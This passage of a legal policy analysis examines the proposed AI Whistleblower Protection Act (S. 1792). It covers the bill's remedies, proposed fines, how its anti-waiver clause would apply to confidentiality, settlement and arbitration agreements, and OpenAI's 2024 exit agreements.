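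The lawyer would still need state law to win punitive damages like Wadler's, and S. 1792 has no clause overriding state claims. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override some state AI laws, but the summary from Rep. Obernolte's office lists common-law remedies among the exceptions.

Section 113 of the U.S. House draft would provide the same relief as S. 1792, in slightly different wording. It is unclear whether amendment 6115 changes the relief. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to the original bill's, but also say the amendment strengthens them by providing "meaningful remedies against retaliation". They don't identify any remedy that S. 1792 lacks.

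### Would the relief deter a rich employer?

Gitau and colleagues argue that a $600,000 payout would matter little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. The payout equals less than an hour of that spending, and the $2.6 million award equals about four hours. Legal fees, bad publicity and the release of internal documents might worry such a company more. However, any of these awards might hurt a small AI company.

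They also claim that a remedy without equity would cover only 20 to 30 percent of the economic harm. Their own pay figures suggest that this estimate is too low for many workers. If equity makes up 44 to 57 percent of annual pay, cash makes up 43 to 56 percent, and doubling the cash would replace roughly 86 to 112 percent of a year's total pay for someone with no other income. The 20 to 30 percent figure is plausible for a long-serving employee who loses several years of accumulated equity.

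The relief would do more to restore a worker's finances than to deter a company, but it may not restore the worker's career. A foreign worker on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A reinstatement order two years later may come too late, and even preliminary reinstatement could come after the deadline. Gitau and colleagues propose work authorisation and protection from deportation for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending.

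The bill has no fines for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would let the Secretary of Labor fine an organisation up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and an individual up to $10,000. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined $50 million for each violation, which would be much harder to dismiss as a business expense. Under the House draft, a major developer that breached the auditing rules could be fined up to $1 million a day, but section 113 sets no fine for firing the employee who reported the breach.

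There are good arguments against the proposed fine. It would go to the government, not the worker, and a percentage of global revenue could be far out of proportion to one manager's decision. It would also invite a constitutional challenge, because the Labor Department would impose it through its own hearings, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission imposed fines before *Jarkesy*. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the government to seek the fine in federal court, where the company could have a jury.

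Gitau and colleagues would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to one year in prison, or up to five if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. They argue that personal liability would influence managers who are not spending their own money. Federal law already punishes retaliation against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime, with up to ten years in prison. It does not cover retaliation for an internal warning about a dangerous but lawful model. Criminal penalties for that would go well beyond most American whistleblower laws, and prosecutions would probably be rare because prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

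The bill would not pay cash awards for tips. Under Dodd-Frank, a whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Supporters of a similar scheme for AI can argue that protection from retaliation only restores what a worker had, while an award could compensate for the risk of never working in the industry again. Critics can answer that large awards might encourage weak tips, or lead workers to go to the government before their employer has had a chance to fix the problem.

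The larger obstacle is funding the awards. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that Congress typically offers awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry. Awards are a share of penalties, and without standards there are few penalties. A warning about a danger that breaks no law would produce none. Fines under the House draft could pay for awards to workers who report breaches of its safety rules, but awards for reporting lawful dangers would still need a separate fund.

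## Contracts that waive rights or require arbitration

AI companies often ask workers to sign contracts that limit what they may disclose and where they may bring legal claims. Under section 3(c) of the U.S. Senate bill, the rights and remedies the bill creates "may not be waived or altered" by any contract, agreement, company policy or condition of work. The clause would affect confidentiality agreements, settlements and arbitration agreements differently.

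### Promises of silence

A confidentiality agreement restricts the sharing of company information, while a non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism of the company, even if it is based on public facts. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, wrote that the bill would override non-disclosure agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley said in remarks published by his office that the bill "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements or ending companies' rights to confidentiality".

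Both descriptions can be right, because the agreement would stay in force but the company could not use it against a protected report. For example, an engineer could give a senator evidence of a model's hacking ability, but the agreement would still forbid the engineer to give the model's design to a competitor.

Section 3(c) doesn't mention confidentiality agreements, so it would apply to them indirectly. Suppose the company fires the engineer for breaking one. The bill protects only a "lawful" act, and the company might argue that a breach of contract is unlawful. The engineer has a good answer, because a contract that made a report unlawful would alter the right to make that report. If the company sued for damages instead, the engineer could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, or that no court may enforce the agreement against a protected report. Bullock and Arnold think the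 clause clearly settles the matter. It probably does, though an express sentence about confidentiality agreements would leave less room for argument.

Section 3(c) overrides only contracts and workplace policies, but statutes also protect trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may not have that immunity, so the company could argue that handing over secret test results was not a lawful act. Congress could remove this risk by extending the 2016 immunity to the dangers that S. 1792 covers.

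Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, a post on the labour law blog OnLabor, weighs that interest against the need for disclosure and prefers S. 1792 to California's SB 53, partly because the federal bill still safeguards employers. A secret given to a senator could still become public, because the Constitution shields members of Congress from liability for what they say in debate, whereas federal officials who leak trade secrets held by their agency can face prosecution. Courts might respond by asking whether the worker took more than the report required. A summary of test results would be much easier to defend than a copy of the model.

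### Settlements

A settlement approved by the Secretary of Labor should still bind the worker, because the bill adopts the aviation whistleblower procedure, which allows such settlements. Section 3(c), read literally, would also undo settlements, since a worker who settles agrees to give up a claim. Even for settlements that do bind the worker, OSHA guidance issued in 2016 tells staff not to approve terms that stop a worker from giving information to the government.

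Private settlements are less certain. Suppose a company fires a tester for a protected report, and the tester accepts $200,000 to release all claims. The Labor Department never sees the agreement. Two months later the tester files a complaint anyway.

The company would rely on *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver* (1974), in which the Supreme Court said that workers cannot waive their rights under job discrimination law in advance but can give up an existing claim in a voluntary settlement. The tester could cite *Taylor v. Progress Energy* (2007), in which a federal appeals court held that a rule against waiving family leave rights also covered past claims, unless the Labor Department or a court had approved the settlement. The department later rewrote the rule to allow private settlements of past claims.

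A court would probably follow *Gardner-Denver*. Employers would pay little for settlements that workers could reopen, so the literal reading would hurt many of the people the Act is supposed to protect.

### The arbitration wording

Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker, with no jury, usually no public hearing and very little chance of appeal. Many employers require it through a predispute arbitration clause in the contract a worker signs when hired.

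Sayidali et al. and Gitau et al. say the bill bars these clauses. Fisher Phillips, whose clients would benefit from a narrower reading, also tells employers that arbitration agreements would not keep workers out of court. The text is less clear because Section 3(c) covers any agreement that requires arbitration, mediation or a similar process "prior to seeking relief" from the Labor Department or a court.

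On a narrow reading, those words forbid only requiring arbitration as a first step. Suppose a worker complains to the Labor Department, waits 180 days and then sues. The employer asks the judge to send the case to arbitration. It argues that the worker has already sought relief without arbitrating first, which is all that section 3(c) guarantees. If the judge agrees, an arbitrator will decide the case instead of a court and jury.

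On a broad reading, no contract could take away the right to sue or the right to a jury. Both are among the rights that a contract may not alter, and the reference to arbitration is only an example. It would also be odd for Congress to forbid an agreement that delays a lawsuit but allow one that prevents it.

The broad reading makes better sense of the bill, but the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 favours employers because it generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress has overridden it in another statute. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court considered how clearly Congress must do this. Customers had sued over the fees on a credit card marketed to people with poor credit. The Credit Repair Organizations Act voided any waiver of their rights and required credit repair companies to tell consumers that they had a "right to sue". The Court ruled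 eight to one that the customers still had to arbitrate. It held that a ban on waiving rights did not guarantee the right to go to court, and that references to lawsuits were too common in federal statutes to be read as a ban on arbitration.

Two of the eight justices, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought the arguments were evenly balanced. They sided with the company because the opponents of arbitration had the burden of showing that Congress had ruled it out. A worker relying on S. 1792 would have the same burden, so equally strong arguments for the two readings would favour the employer.

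Congress has met the Court's standard before. In 2010 it amended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to provide that "no predispute arbitration agreement shall be valid or enforceable" if it requires arbitration of a whistleblower's retaliation claim. In *CompuCredit*, the Court quoted the same wording from a law protecting commodities whistleblowers as an example of a clear restriction. S. 1792 omits this wording, although the Anti-Money Laundering Act, the model for its remedies, includes it.

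*Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014) shows how such an omission can force a worker into arbitration. Boris Khazin reviewed financial products for the brokerage and told his supervisor that the price of one of them broke securities rules. The company later fired him, and he sued under the retaliation provision of the Dodd-Frank Act. That act had added the arbitration ban to Sarbanes-Oxley and similar bans to other whistleblower provisions, but not to the one Khazin used. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the difference as deliberate and sent him to arbitration.

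An AI worker would have a stronger case than either Khazin or the credit card customers, because section 3(c) mentions arbitration and bars contracts that "alter" rights as well as those that waive them. A court would probably adopt the broad reading, but the employer could still delay the case for a long time by arguing for the narrow one. If a judge refuses to order arbitration, the employer can appeal immediately, and under *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) the trial court must pause the case until the appeal ends. Copying the sentence from Sarbanes-Oxley into the bill would leave the employer with very little basis for an appeal.

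S. 1792 may go further than Sarbanes-Oxley in one respect, because its wording is not limited to predispute agreements. A worker who agreed to arbitrate after being fired might still be able to go to the Labor Department instead.

The later texts do not clear up the doubt. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft replaces "prior to" with "before", which does not change the meaning. Sayidali and colleagues suggest that amendment 6115 also bars predispute arbitration clauses, but they don't quote its wording. Section 113 would affect confidentiality agreements more, because it drops the bill's protection for reports of dangers that don't involve a violation of law. A worker who made such a report might have no right for the anti-waiver clause to preserve.

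### Contracts signed before enactment

S. 1792 has no effective date, so it would take effect on the day it became law. Section 3(c) applies to "any contract", with no exception for those signed before enactment. If a company retaliated after enactment, it would have difficulty relying on a confidentiality agreement from 2024, because the worker would be enforcing a new right against new conduct. Retaliation before enactment would almost certainly fall outside the bill. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to apply new damages to past conduct without a clear instruction from Congress.

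The bill's effect on arbitration clauses signed before its enactment is less certain. After Congress added the ban to Sarbanes-Oxley, trial judges disagreed about whether it applied to agreements that workers had already signed. A Massachusetts judge applied it to an earlier agreement in *Pezza v. Investors Capital* (2011), reasoning that the ban only changed which tribunal would hear the case. A Nevada judge refused to do so in *Henderson v. Masco Framing* (2011), reasoning that the ban would take away a contractual right. S. 1792 could avoid this problem the way Congress did in a 2022 law on sexual harassment claims, which covers every dispute that arises after enactment, whatever the date of the contract.

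### OpenAI's exit agreements

Exit agreements that came to light in May 2024 required departing OpenAI employees to accept very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. According to Bullock and Arnold, the terms would essentially have stopped them indefinitely from criticising the company, even on the basis of public information. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million.

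If S. 1792 had been in force, someone who signed could still have made some disclosures safely:

| What the former employee does | Would the bill override the agreement? |
|---|---|
| Tells a senator that the company is ignoring a model's ability to attack power grids | Yes |
| Warns the Attorney General that thieves could copy the company's newest model | Yes |
| Emails the company's head of security about either problem | Yes |
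| Tells a newspaper about either problem | No |
| Signs a public letter calling for stronger safety rules | No |
| Criticises the company's business strategy on a blog | No |

Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, so the bill would not have protected the speech for which he risked his equity. It might not have protected the equity either. The bill forbids punishment "because of" a protected report, and OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign whether or not they had reported anything. An employee who lost equity only for refusing to sign would have no retaliation claim. But if an employee signed, later went to a senator, and lost the equity for doing so, that would be retaliation against a former worker, and the signed promise would be no defence.

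OpenAI apologised quickly and promised not to enforce the terms. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later that year about the company's alleged use of illegally restrictive agreements. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the terms, and that other AI companies could still propose similar ones.

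### The three gaps

S. 1792 would make a waiver unenforceable, but it has no penalty for asking a worker to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that the bill therefore helps people only after they have spoken, which is one of three gaps they identified. A researcher who is still deciding whether to call a regulator may not know that an agreement is unenforceable, or may fear an expensive lawsuit even if the company would eventually lose. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, as finding that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reports for these reasons.

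One proposal is for Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The rule bars anyone from impeding a person's communication with the commission about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The commission does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs for discussing the interviews without permission. The commission knew of no one the warning had stopped from contacting it.

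Sayidali and colleagues report that the commission brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty. That penalty, against J.P. Morgan Securities, concerned agreements with clients, not workers, so it shows how broad the rule is more than what an employer would pay. Penalties against employers have usually been much smaller. The rule wouldn't cover a warning about a dangerous model unless the warning involved a possible securities violation, such as lying to investors about the danger.

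SB 53 already goes further than S. 1792 on this point, because it forbids large AI developers from even making contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks. Gitau and colleagues have drafted a wider federal ban. It would cover any agreement that workers could reasonably understand to restrict a protected report, even if the employer never tried to enforce it. Companies could comply cheaply by adding a sentence to their contracts that explains which reports remain allowed, and their trade secrets would be at least as safe as under S. 1792.

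However, the ban would need its own penalty. A worker who has only received an unlawful contract has lost no wages, so double back pay would give them nothing. The fines that Gitau and colleagues propose would apply only to violations of subsection (a), the bill's ban on retaliation. Unless Congress put the new ban in that subsection or extended the fines to it, an employer might risk very little by ignoring it.

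Another gap concerns outside testers whom the AI company does not pay. The company can withdraw their access to its models under its terms of service. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking those terms can be a fair reason to cut someone off, but they worry that a company could use the same power against a researcher who finds something inconvenient. Section 3(c) would not help an unpaid researcher, who would have no rights under the bill that a contract could waive.

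S. 1792 would partly protect staff at independent testing organisations. It would stop their employer from punishing them for reporting an AI company's conduct to a regulator, but it would not stop an AI company that paid them nothing from ending their access to its models. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and let them go directly to federal court when a Labor Department complaint did not suit their situation. This would fit organised testing well, but it would do less for independent researchers who examine public models without an agreement, whom Sayidali and colleagues also want to protect.

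The remaining gap concerns equity. A private company controls when staff can sell their shares, so it can put pressure on them without dismissing anyone. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the bill covers a company that takes back equity, and they propose a sentence expressly making this a form of retaliation. The existing ban on discriminating "in any other manner" probably already covers both taking back equity and excluding a whistleblower from a share sale, but the extra sentence would save workers from having to sue to find out. It would not have helped Kokotajlo, whose equity was at risk because he refused to promise silence. To protect someone in his position, Congress would have to forbid companies from demanding that promise.
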